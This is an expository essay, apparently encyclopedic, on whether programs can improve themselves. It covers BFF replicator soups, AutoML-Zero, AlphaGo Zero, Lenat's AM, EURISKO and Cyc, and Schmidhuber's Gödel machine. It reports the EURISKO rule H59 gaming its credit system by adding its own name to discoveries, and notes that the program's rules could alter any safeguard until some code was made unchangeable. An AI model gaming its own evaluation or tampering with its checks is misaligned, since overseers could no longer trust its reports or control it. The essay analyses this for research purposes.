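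In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tried to do without the hand-written ancestor. They filled a "soup" with about 131,000 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values were instructions in BFF, the very simple programming language they used. The computer picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps, then separated the halves and returned them to the soup. A BFF program reads and writes the same memory that holds its code, so a run usually changed both programs. The researchers did not score programs or reward them for doing anything.

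In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. One typical replicator is a short loop that copies itself onto its neighbour one character at a time. The copy is backwards, but the program reads the same in both directions, so the copy works too.

The team then checked whether working replicators had been in the soup by chance from the start. They stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found that replicators had taken over in only three. When they planted a hand-written replicator in the soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs, so probably only about one random soup in 70 had a working replicator at or near the start. Takeovers happened about as often with random mutation turned off. The team concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

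After the takeover, better copiers sometimes replaced worse ones. In an experiment with the instructions of the Z80, a real computer chip, early replicators copied themselves in a roundabout way, and later ones used the chip's instructions for copying blocks of memory. But the team reported no program that did more than copy itself and compete or cooperate with other copiers. How much complexity such a system can produce, and whether anyone can guide it towards more complex functions, were among the questions they listed as open.

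Replicators also did not arise from random bytes in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, or in a modified version of it, in billions of executions. The shortest replicators the team could write were 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in the modified version. Both spread quickly when inserted. The team thought length was an important reason that none arose by chance. Each additional byte that must have one exact value makes a replicator take 256 times as long to find by random sampling.

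Two members of the team later helped to weaken the conclusion about self-modification. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues described in *BFF* a detector that can recognise a replicator when it first appears, before it has taken over. The detector runs a candidate program next to random noise, runs the resulting copy next to fresh noise, and continues for five generations. It repeats this in separate trials and counts how many of the 64 bytes come out the same. The researchers used it to compare the soup with the simplest alternative, generating random programs one after another and testing each.

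| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found, on average |
|---|---|
| Soup in which programs overwrite one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, every value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

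The soup found replicators about six times faster than uniform random sampling, so self-modification helped. But the researchers did about ten times better than the soup just by making instructions more common. Adding the value 64 also helps, because the two programs start 64 bytes apart on the joined strip, and a copier that starts reading and writing that far apart needs no extra code to line up the copy. In the model of proposer and evaluator, the two changes together raised *p* from one in 29 million to one in 94,000, although the proposals were still random.

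A replicator cannot spread and take over under random sampling, because the programs never interact. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the soup from combining copied pieces of code into longer ones beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under a tight limit and much more slowly when the limit ruled out copying, but they could no longer take over. They concluded that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search for programs. They still believe that living things gain a great deal from recombination, in which organisms mix genes from different sources. Since recombination evolved, evolution has probably improved its own proposer to some extent, which makes it a less pure case of weak self-improvement than Yudkowsky's account suggests.

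### Evolving a learning algorithm from an empty program

A program that copies itself becomes common without anyone selecting it. For programs to evolve a different ability, somebody usually has to write a test for it. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) wrote a test for the ability to learn from examples and used random mutation to search for programs that passed.

Each candidate program had one part that prepared the memory, one that made predictions, and one that adjusted the memory after the program received the right answer. In the main experiments all three parts began empty, and mutations filled them with instructions from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations, such as addition, sines and matrix multiplication. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out calculus and anything specific to machine learning.

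The search kept a population of 100 programs on each processor. In each cycle it picked ten at random, copied the most accurate and usually mutated the copy, then removed the oldest program. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, fill one of the three parts with random instructions, or change a value that an instruction used. To measure accuracy, the computer trained each program to tell two kinds of object apart in simplified versions of small photographs, then tested it on photographs it had not seen. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores, and Real and colleagues stated in a competition entry that a single experiment evaluated a trillion programs.

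The first useful programs had fixed numbers written into their code. Later ones used gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its error. The search then found several refinements that researchers had invented in previous decades, such as adding noise to the input and combining the numbers from different stages of training. The researchers tuned the constants in the best program and tested it on full-size versions of the photographs. It was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.65% for a still simpler linear method.

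These were modest baselines even in 2020, because the list of operations could not express some techniques used by the best image classifiers. In a blog post also called *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

The search also found backpropagation, the method that works out how much each number in a neural network contributed to an error, but in an easier experiment. The programs started as random instructions, but their lengths matched a known solution, and they could use only the operations that a two-layer network needs. When the researchers scored programs on a single task, the search found one with the right numbers for that task written into its code. When they scored programs on 100 tasks that each needed different numbers, no fixed set worked for all of them, and the search found a program that learned the numbers by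 backpropagation. The search changed programs at random in both cases, so the learning method appeared because the test had changed.

Evolution did better than pure random search because it could build on partial successes. For the easiest task, fitting a straight-line relationship, about one random program in ten million was good enough, and evolution found such programs five times more efficiently than random search. For harder tasks, where good programs might be as rare as one in a trillion, Real and Liang found that evolution was tens of thousands of times more efficient. Yudkowsky had expected generic methods to succeed on problems like these, where small changes lead gradually to a solution.

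Human engineering also improved the search. In a smaller comparison, Real and colleagues ran the basic search 30 times, and no run produced a program better than a plain neural network. They then let processors exchange programs, skipped programs that behaved identically to earlier ones, added a second set of images, and stopped testing weak candidates early. With all four changes, about half of the runs succeeded.

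The researchers made these improvements to the search themselves. The search discovered ways of learning from examples but never used them to learn which mutations were likely to help, so its mutations stayed random throughout. Real and colleagues noted that some earlier projects had looked for programs that improve themselves, and said they had dropped that requirement. AlphaEvolve, a later system, uses a language model instead of random mutation to propose changes.

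### From random play to superhuman Go

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, reached a much higher level in much less time. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it started with random neural network parameters and played against itself, without seeing any human games.

The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. A separate procedure, called tree search, uses these outputs to look ahead. It tries promising moves, follows them with promising replies, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. In the first training run it did this 1,600 times before each move. The search usually finds a much better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer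 to the conclusions of the search, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

For each position, training tries to reduce the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

In the first term, *z* is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and *v* is the network's forecast of *z*, so the term is large when the forecast was wrong. In the second, *π* is the probability the search gave a move, *p* is the network's own probability for it, and Σ adds up the results for all the moves. This term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The last term, weighted by the constant *c*, discourages large parameters *θ*, which helps stop the network from memorising particular games.

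Silver and colleagues first trained the program for three days, during which it played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A second version with a larger network trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. It then won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 out of 60 online games against leading professionals.

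AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game because the rules of Go always produce a winner, even when both players move at random. Even terrible play therefore provides some information about which positions are better. The result of one game is weak evidence about any single move, since a player can blunder and still win, but these errors tend to average out over millions of games. As the program improved, so did its opponent, which kept the games informative. Random computer programs rarely provide such useful information, because most of them fail completely and a score of zero doesn't indicate what to change.

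AlphaGo Zero changed its parameters millions of times, but it could not change how it learned. People had designed the tree search, the quantity that training reduces and the structure of the network, and the program had no way to alter them. The structure alone made a large difference to playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained networks of several designs on the same collection of games and compared them on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining two networks into one added about another 600.

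Tree search mattered even more. The fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead, and the complete program, which used tree search, was rated 5,185. So much of the program's strength came from a procedure that people had supplied before the first game.

### Narrow gains can compound

AlphaGo Zero is hard to reconcile with the claim that gains compound only in a system with general intelligence. It could only play Go, yet each improvement to its network helped the search produce better training examples, which improved the network again. In the model's terms, *p* rose during training.

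AlphaGo Zero's gains could compound because it trained on games it played against itself, so as it got better at judging positions, it had better games to learn from. Most narrow abilities don't compound this way. A more accurate image classifier, for example, is no better at designing image classifiers. The claim that an AI must already be generally intelligent to improve itself is therefore false if it covers every kind of compounding, but it may still hold for a system that has to redesign its own method of learning. Programming might be another narrow skill that compounds, since a better programmer can write a better programming system. But programming has no test of a redesigned learner that is as reliable, or takes as little computation, as using the rules of Go to decide who won a game.

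*AutoML-Zero* counts against a different part of Yudkowsky's account. He thought that an AI without significant intelligence would only ever rewrite code in ways that left the method unchanged. But random mutation changed the method by replacing fixed numbers with gradient descent, and nothing in the system understood what either was for. He could reply that mutation was an outside process and the evolving programs never changed themselves. Still, if blind changes and a good test can discover a new method, understanding speeds up the search but isn't strictly required.

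The size of the speedup matters, and in these cases it is large. The BFF researchers cut their random search about 300-fold by using a little knowledge of how BFF programs work. Evolution produced general intelligence without understanding or a designed test, but repeating its method may take an impractical amount of computation. The computer systems needed much less time, but they either produced only programs that copy themselves or depended on tests people had written for one kind of task. None of these cases shows a way for an unintelligent program to become generally intelligent by rewriting itself with a practical amount of computation.

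## EURISKO and Cyc: self-changing rules, then knowledge first

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat gave his programs much more to start with than random code. AM, which he completed at Stanford University in 1976, began with 115 mathematical concepts and several hundred rules of thumb for exploring them. In its successor, EURISKO, the rules could also change other rules, including themselves. Both programs made discoveries for a while and then stalled. Lenat came to think that they had started with too little knowledge, and in 1984 he began a project called Cyc, in which people would enter the missing knowledge by hand.

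### How AM found new concepts

AM began with set theory, the mathematics of collections of objects. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how its rules led from there to prime numbers. AM got from combining two sets to addition, and then to multiplication. One rule was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to finding divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM then produced a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

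AM took these steps by editing short programs. Each concept came with a test, often only a couple of lines in the programming language Lisp, for whether something was an example of it. The test for "set of sets", for instance, checked that an object and all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave AM a test for lists of lists, and it could then look for examples of the new concept and for patterns among them. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), Lisp expresses many useful mathematical ideas briefly, so a small edit to one often produces another. AM had also started with the concept of a "bag", a collection that may contain the same item twice, which is the natural way to represent the numbers in a sum. Lenat therefore attached little significance to its rediscovery of arithmetic.

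After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. New concepts built on older ones, so the code for their tests had grown to half a page, and a small edit to code that long usually does damage. Lenat also suspected that rules written for sets did not suit numbers. He added some rules, which raised the share slightly, and then decided to let the program improve its own rules.

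### Rules that change other rules

EURISKO stored each concept as a frame, which is like a form with named slots. The frame for a weapon in a war game, for example, had slots for the categories it belonged to, its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and who or what had created the frame. Rules were frames too, with slots for the conditions for using the rule, the actions to take, and how well the rule had worked. A rule that applied to concepts could therefore apply to rules. One rule recommended trying a more general version of any operation that had often succeeded, and it could act on multiplication, on another rule, or on itself.

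EURISKO chose its work from agendas, which were lists of tasks in order of priority. Each topic, such as games or number theory, had its own agenda. EURISKO first chose a topic, then took the top task from its agenda and found the rules that might help with it. Those rules ran until they finished or the time for the task ran out. The program then recorded the results, and if the task had failed, it could add new tasks that might make a second attempt succeed.

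In an example Lenat described, a rule called H12 had often succeeded, so another rule put the task of generalising it on an agenda. When EURISKO reached that task, a third rule changed H12's first condition, a quick check of whether H12 might be relevant. The check had required several things to be true at once, and the third rule replaced "and" with "or" so that any one of them would do. The new version passed the quick check much more often but passed the full check that followed no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it.

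EURISKO then wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited changing "and" to "or" in any rule's conditions, another generalising the quick check, and another changing the main connecting word in any slot. Most of these rules were probably too broad, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. In the end it kept the first and a variant of the second.

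This was recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because the surviving rules made EURISKO less likely to propose bad changes to its rules. But Lenat found that testing a rule took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the rule was any good.

EURISKO could also change the code that ran its agendas, which was Lenat's original reason for storing that code in frames. He wrote that this "always resulted in bugs", and he blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. It had a little more success with smaller pieces of code. Lisp has two common equality tests. EQUAL compares the contents of two objects, while the faster EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO found that EQ is a special case of EQUAL and substituted it in parts of its own code.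 Most of these substitutions introduced errors, but occasionally one improved the code.

### Fleets and circuits

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of ships. Lenat entered the American championship in 1981 without having played the game. He had given EURISKO 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to calculate that the best fleet was about twenty very large ships, and most other players brought similar fleets.

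EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. The changes were random at first. As patterns appeared, such as an advantage for more ships and heavier armour, the program turned them into rules that limited which changes it tried next. After some 10,000 battles, according to Johnson, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle at the tournament, the first exchange of fire reduced the enemy from 20 ships to 15 and EURISKO's fleet from 96 to 81. After the fourth exchange, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. Most opponents surrendered early, and EURISKO's fleet won the championship.

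The fleet exploited gaps in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 dropped to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that such discoveries had little to do with real naval design. He even thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet would look like.

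The organisers changed the tournament rules for 1982, and many of EURISKO's best designs became illegal or useless. But some of the program's own more general rules still applied, notably one that recommended nearly extreme choices. The 1982 fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, also won. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would discontinue the tournament if Lenat entered and won again, and he retired the program.

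EURISKO's gains in Traveller compounded for a time, since each lesson narrowed the search for the next one. A simulation of biological evolution gave a clearer comparison. When mutations were random, the animals hardly improved. EURISKO then wrote rules that linked changes which had occurred together in successful animals. Animals could then gain thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation, and they improved rapidly. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that a good designer makes related changes together. But EURISKO found the links by simple correlation, without understanding why those changes went together.

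In circuit design, EURISKO worked on chips with several layers of components. It produced a simple device that carries out two logical operations at once, which Lenat's group used as a building block for its designs. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the work took ten times as much computing as designing the fleets had. Human judgment shaped this search too. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, decided that the program was working at too low a level of detail, and the group moved it to a higher one. Some results were of doubtful use, including a memory cell that would work most efficiently on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist in it.

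EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Lenat counted 11 of these as valuable new rules, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory.

### How much of the work was Lenat's

During the Traveller work, Lenat read through the night's results each morning, deleted rules he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Lenat was thus part of the evaluator, so the two wins do not show what the program could have achieved without him.

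EURISKO's own evaluator could go badly wrong. H59, one of the first rules the program created, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what H59 was doing so well. They eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program credited the rules on that list, so H59's worth rose although it had discovered nothing.

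A stricter way of awarding credit would not have solved the problem, because EURISKO's rules could change any safeguard in the program. Another new rule told EURISKO to delete every rule it had written, and that rule was among the first deleted. Lenat's group finally put a small amount of code where no rule could alter it. H59 shows why the evaluator, or at least the code that protects it, should be in that fixed layer.

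Other researchers had trouble finding out exactly how Lenat's programs worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) wrote that the techniques used in AM were "somewhat obscure" despite the program's impressive performance. They also criticised a wider habit in AI research of building a complicated program and publishing a theory of how it worked that might not match the program in detail. Readers then took the program's success as support for the theory, although the program might have succeeded for other reasons. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies to find what caused its successes and failures.

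Haase (1987), who built a successor to EURISKO called Cyrano at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM's promise "was not borne out". But he pointed out that Lenat had tried to explain what went wrong, whereas AI researchers usually abandoned a project after showing a handful of examples. Few people could check Lenat's explanations because, according to LessWrong, neither EURISKO's code nor its technical specifications became public until his death in 2023. The Traveller wins are the best evidence that the program worked, because they happened in public against opponents who were trying to beat it. But the evidence that it improved its own rules comes mainly from Lenat.

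### Why the programs stalled

Lenat and Brown answered the question for AM in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which followed Ritchie and Hanna's critique in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. AM had opened up new areas of mathematics but could not find powerful new rules of thumb for exploring them. Lenat had expected to fix this easily by adding rules of thumb to the subjects the program explored, but the results were terrible. He explained that a rule's conditions and actions were large blocks of Lisp, some over a page long. Lisp is well suited to mathematics but not especially to rules of thumb, so editing the blocks usually produced nonsense.

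He remedied this by changing the representation, the form in which the program stored its rules. Over six years, his group divided each rule's conditions and actions among dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small edits then produced useful rules again. In simple cases, EURISKO could add slots itself. When the slot for a circuit's parts became overloaded, for example, the program divided it into separate slots for gates, wires and so on.

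Some direct evidence supports this explanation, since the program found better rules after the representation changed. In the model of proposer and evaluator, a good representation raises *p*, the chance that a proposal helps, even if the proposals stay nearly blind. The BFF researchers got a similar effect when they made instructions more common in their random programs. But Lenat's group also changed other things during those six years, and Lenat admitted that his argument was circular, because he used his criteria for a suitable subject to explain the same successes and failures he had drawn them from.

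The new representation did not keep EURISKO going indefinitely, and by 1987 Lenat preferred a different explanation for why it stalled. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that AM and EURISKO probably had enough methods but had started with too little knowledge. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees. A system learns new things by relating them to what it already knows, so one that knows little learns slowly. Lenat had expected the limit to be computing time, and had hoped it would be the need for new representations.

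Their clearest evidence about knowledge came from Dendral, a program that works out the structure of chemical compounds. In one problem, the limits of three-dimensional space left 42,867,912 possible structures. General chemical knowledge and rules for reading one kind of measurement reduced these to about a million, and rules for reading a second kind left only one. Dendral shows how far knowledge can narrow a search, but it used expert knowledge of chemistry, while Lenat and Feigenbaum thought EURISKO had lacked everyday knowledge, such as the fact that water flows downhill. Four years earlier, Lenat had thought the lack of common sense helped EURISKO in Traveller.

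Both of Lenat's views could be right, because Traveller was an unusual subject. Its rules were complete, so EURISKO could simulate a battle and see who won. Most subjects have no such simulator, and a program without one needs another way to tell whether an idea is sensible. Even a good simulator limits what a program can discover. Lenat pointed out that a program learning from a simulation of Newton's physics might discover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

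Yudkowsky gave a third explanation in a 2008 blog post. He thought that access to its own rules did not help EURISKO because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people search a huge number of possibilities quickly. This differs from the everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted to supply, since a person may know a million facts without seeing which change to a program is worth trying. EURISKO's failures with its own control code fit this explanation well. But the explanation is hard to test, because nobody has a measure of insight apart from success in the search, and if EURISKO had kept improving, Yudkowsky could have said that it had enough insight.

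According to a summary of Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, also from 2008, a process that is good at improving other processes should either stop improving or improve explosively when turned on itself. Progress at anything like a human pace would be extremely unlikely. EURISKO did stop improving, but so would a program that had a poor representation or too little knowledge, so this result doesn't favour Yudkowsky's explanation over the other two.

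### Cyc and the point where learning takes over

The knowledge explanation led to a prediction that was testable, but only at great expense. Lenat and Feigenbaum graphed how fast a system gains knowledge from entry by hand, from reading and from its own experiments. Entry by hand adds knowledge at a roughly constant rate. Reading and experiments add almost nothing when the system knows little, but both get faster as it learns more, so reading should eventually overtake entry by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected people to build the store of knowledge for about a decade and the system to learn mainly from language for another decade. By the end of that, it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge and would have to do research to learn more.

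Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the first stage would need less than a million frames, two person-centuries of work and $50 million. One calculation behind the million came from Minsky, who supposed that a person stores four new items in long-term memory every hour from birth to adulthood. Another multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. They thought that between 20% and 50% of the million would probably be enough for the system to communicate and draw analogies. At 2,000 working hours a year, each person would have to add two and a half frames an hour to reach the full million.

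Cyc's staff worked through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence. They recorded some of its facts but were more interested in what its writers assumed readers already knew. For example, a person who reads that Napoleon's death saddened Wellington knows that Wellington outlived him. Lenat knew Cyc was a gamble. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that few people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works", and that anyone who does should take it.

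Lenat (1995) reported on the first eleven years in *CYC*.

| | Plan in 1987 | Cyc in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 years | 11 years |
| Work | About 200 person-years | About 100 person-years |
| Size | Under 1 million frames, of which 20–50% might be enough | About 100,000 general concepts |
| Statements entered by hand | No figure | About 1 million |

Each frame in the 1987 plan represents one concept, so Cyc had reached about a tenth of its full size with half of the planned work. The comparison is rough because the 1995 figure counts general concepts, and the plan may have included more specific ones. On these numbers, each concept took about two hours, five times as long as planned, partly because the staff wrote about ten statements for each one.

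The crossover had not come by 1995. People had entered a million statements by hand, and this kind of work had taken up most of the project's time. Cyc had also inferred millions more from what people had told it. Such inference does not give a system the information people left out, as reading a new book would.

Because Cyc was still much smaller than planned, the 1995 figures are stronger evidence against the timetable than against the theory. But over the next decade there was no sign that the project was getting back on schedule. Feigenbaum (2003) wrote that language-processing programs still lagged in understanding what words mean, and that vision programs still lacked a breadth of knowledge. According to the plan he had written with Lenat, a system with human-level breadth should by then have been only a few years away.

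A language model begins with random parameters and learns from text from the start, without a hand-made store of common sense, and it can still answer the question about Wellington and Napoleon. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a capable system needs to know a great deal, but wrong that people would have to build the first store of knowledge by hand. They had written that learning would not be an effective way to reach the point where learning speeds up, and the 1987 paper had included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of vain hopes.

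The success of language models does not show that EURISKO stalled for lack of knowledge, since they differ from it in almost every other way. A fair test would give EURISKO's rules access to a large store of knowledge and change nothing else.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Many AI researchers took the stalled programs as evidence that unlimited self-improvement is impossible, so they called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall reports that people who use this term mention AM and EURISKO more often than any of the other later programs. He found this ironic because those two had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted.

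The main argument for calling it a fallacy is fifty years of experience. Hall divides the programs of that period into those that learned from experience, but only within an area people had defined in advance, and general ones that "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The most obvious way for a program to extend its abilities is to write more code, but research on programs that write programs had almost disappeared by 2007. The main remaining approach, genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, ran into the same limit on complexity as AM and EURISKO.

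A second argument comes from animals, and Hall extends it to people. Humans learn fast during fixed phases of childhood, such as the one for language, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No individual has shown runaway self-improvement. The third argument is that a learner's bias limits what it can learn. Hall replies that one person may be stuck with the wrong bias, but a community contains people with many different biases and can eventually find one that fits.

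He also gives several arguments for the other side. If larger structures always made improvements harder to find, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life, just as AM stopped when its definitions grew long. Since evolution continued, he infers that something keeps its search manageable as organisms become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy it.

Hall also compares modern humans with Neanderthals. Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. He thinks the best explanation is that modern humans had a general and unlimited ability to learn.

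Hall is most convinced by an argument about the scientific community. A scientist has a slow memory and eventually dies, but science as a whole keeps what its members learn. It can also replace a mistaken theory that many of them spent their careers defending. Hall sees no upper limit on what such a community could learn. He adds that research requires an IQ of about 140 and that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He concludes that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before they could improve themselves without limit. Any explosive growth would therefore come later and more slowly than people had imagined.

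This conclusion does not follow from Hall's arguments. If science can improve without limit, a community of scientists is sufficient, but something much less capable might be too. Hall suggests that evolution, which has no intelligence, may also improve without limit. If he is right, no level of intelligence is necessary.

The IQ figure doesn't establish a minimum either. It describes the people who become scientists, and their number depends partly on how many research jobs a society pays for. Hall concedes that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. Science also progressed largely through writing, instruments and ways of checking claims, which improve a community's memory and its evaluator more than its members' intelligence. A group of moderately capable AIs with good tests and shared records might therefore keep improving in cases where a single brilliant AI would stop.

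Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because programs that write programs were among the least developed parts of AI. But programming was one of the first kinds of skilled work that language models did well. A system may therefore be able to work on its own code long before it matches a research scientist in other ways. EURISKO, by contrast, had access to its own control code but was too poor a programmer to improve it.

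## The Gödel machine: self-rewriting by proof

Lenat put some of EURISKO's code where its rules could not change it, so that they could not tamper with their own evaluation. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different safeguard. His program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that judges changes, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The machine starts with no skill beyond systematic search, so it looks like a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim.

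### How the machine works

The machine begins with two programs that share a computer. The problem solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to both programs. The designers also supply a utility function, a formula for what the machine should achieve. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

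*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)].

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, *T* is the last moment of the machine's lifetime, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, given the current state of the machine and its environment. Computation also takes time, so a long search for a small improvement may not be worthwhile.

The proof searcher can prove things about the machine only if it has axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. Schmidhuber lists six kinds.

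| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The counter that tracks the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere |
| Rewards and costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11" |
| Environment | Inputs follow one of a known set of probability distributions |
| Arithmetic and probability | The standard rules of both |
| Starting state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory were "010" at the start |
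| Utility function | The formula above |

The axioms about the starting state cover the machine's own software. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. Each can read the machine's memory, write a candidate replacement for the machine's software, and build a proof line by line. It can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has just observed in its own memory, so no invalid step can enter the proof. If the last line proves that the machine will do better by switching to the replacement than by continuing to search, it switches. The replacement may then overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher. The hardware is the fixed layer that Turing thought every learning machine must have.

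### What the optimality theorem establishes

Schmidhuber calls the line that permits a rewrite the target theorem. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*u*[*s*(*t*) with switch = 1, *Env*(*t*)] > *u*[*s*(*t*) with switch = 0, *Env*(*t*)],

where *s*(*t*) is the state of the machine at time *t* and *Env*(*t*) is the state of its environment. The switch is a single bit, which is 1 if the machine runs the replacement and 0 if it carries on as before.

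The global optimality theorem applies to every rewrite that the machine makes after proving such a line. It assumes that the designers can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Under those assumptions, making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short. If the switch stays at 0, the machine continues to search, so the value of that option already includes any better replacement it would find later. The value of switching likewise includes all the changes that the new program later makes. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine needs no separate level to improve its improver, nor any further levels above that.

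"Optimal" has a limited meaning here, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher would find. Suppose the machine can prove that one rewrite will bring 10 extra units of reward. Another would bring 100, but the searcher would not find it within the machine's lifetime. The rewrite worth 10 is then globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. A poor searcher makes waiting less valuable, so a modest change more easily counts as optimal.

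The axioms can also be consistent but false. If they describe a chip that never makes errors, the machine may prove that a rewrite helps and then fail on a real chip. Schmidhuber recognised that all physical hardware makes errors and suggested a version of the machine whose theorems are true only with a stated probability.

If the axioms are true, the design solves the problem caused in EURISKO by H59, a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. H59 would have failed this test, as long as the utility function rewarded discoveries rather than credit for them.

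### Whether a blind search is enough

In theory, the Gödel machine is a counterexample to the claim that gains compound only in a system with general intelligence. Its searcher starts with no information about which changes are promising, yet it can find a proof that a faster searcher would be better, switch to that searcher, and find the next improvement sooner. If the machine counts as generally intelligent from the start because it can in principle work on any problem its designers can formalise, then a few pages of code for trying every possibility count as general intelligence. Yudkowsky could hardly accept that, since he refused to call even neural networks generally intelligent.

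In the model of proposer and evaluator, the Gödel machine has a very low *p* (the chance that a proposal helps), but its *f* (the share of bad changes that the evaluator passes) is zero if the axioms are true. Its evaluator also rejects many good changes because the machine can't find proofs for them, whereas the model assumed that every good change passes. If only a fraction *h* of good changes pass, the expected gain per proposal falls from *gp* to *gph*.

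Requiring proof can forfeit much of the possible gain. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 helps, and the machine can prove the benefit of one good change in 1,000. If a good change brings a benefit of *g*, the expected gain is 0.000001*g* per proposal. A test that passes every good change and one bad change in 2,000 has an expected gain of about 0.0005*g*, or 500 times as much, if a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good. The advantage disappears if a typical bad change does more than about twice that harm. Testing is therefore a better choice than proof when mistakes are easy to undo, but not when one bad change could destroy the machine.

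Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel had shown in 1931 that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber thought this was no cause for worry, because humans could not do much about an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt changes they can't prove will help, and many of those changes work. His own group had earlier used the success-story algorithm, which let a program modify itself and later undid the changes that had not increased its rate of reward.

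He had a good reason to want proof as well. A machine with only one life cannot try one lifelong strategy and then go back to try another, but it may be able to use a proof to predict a strategy's result in much less time than following it would take.

### What a proof costs

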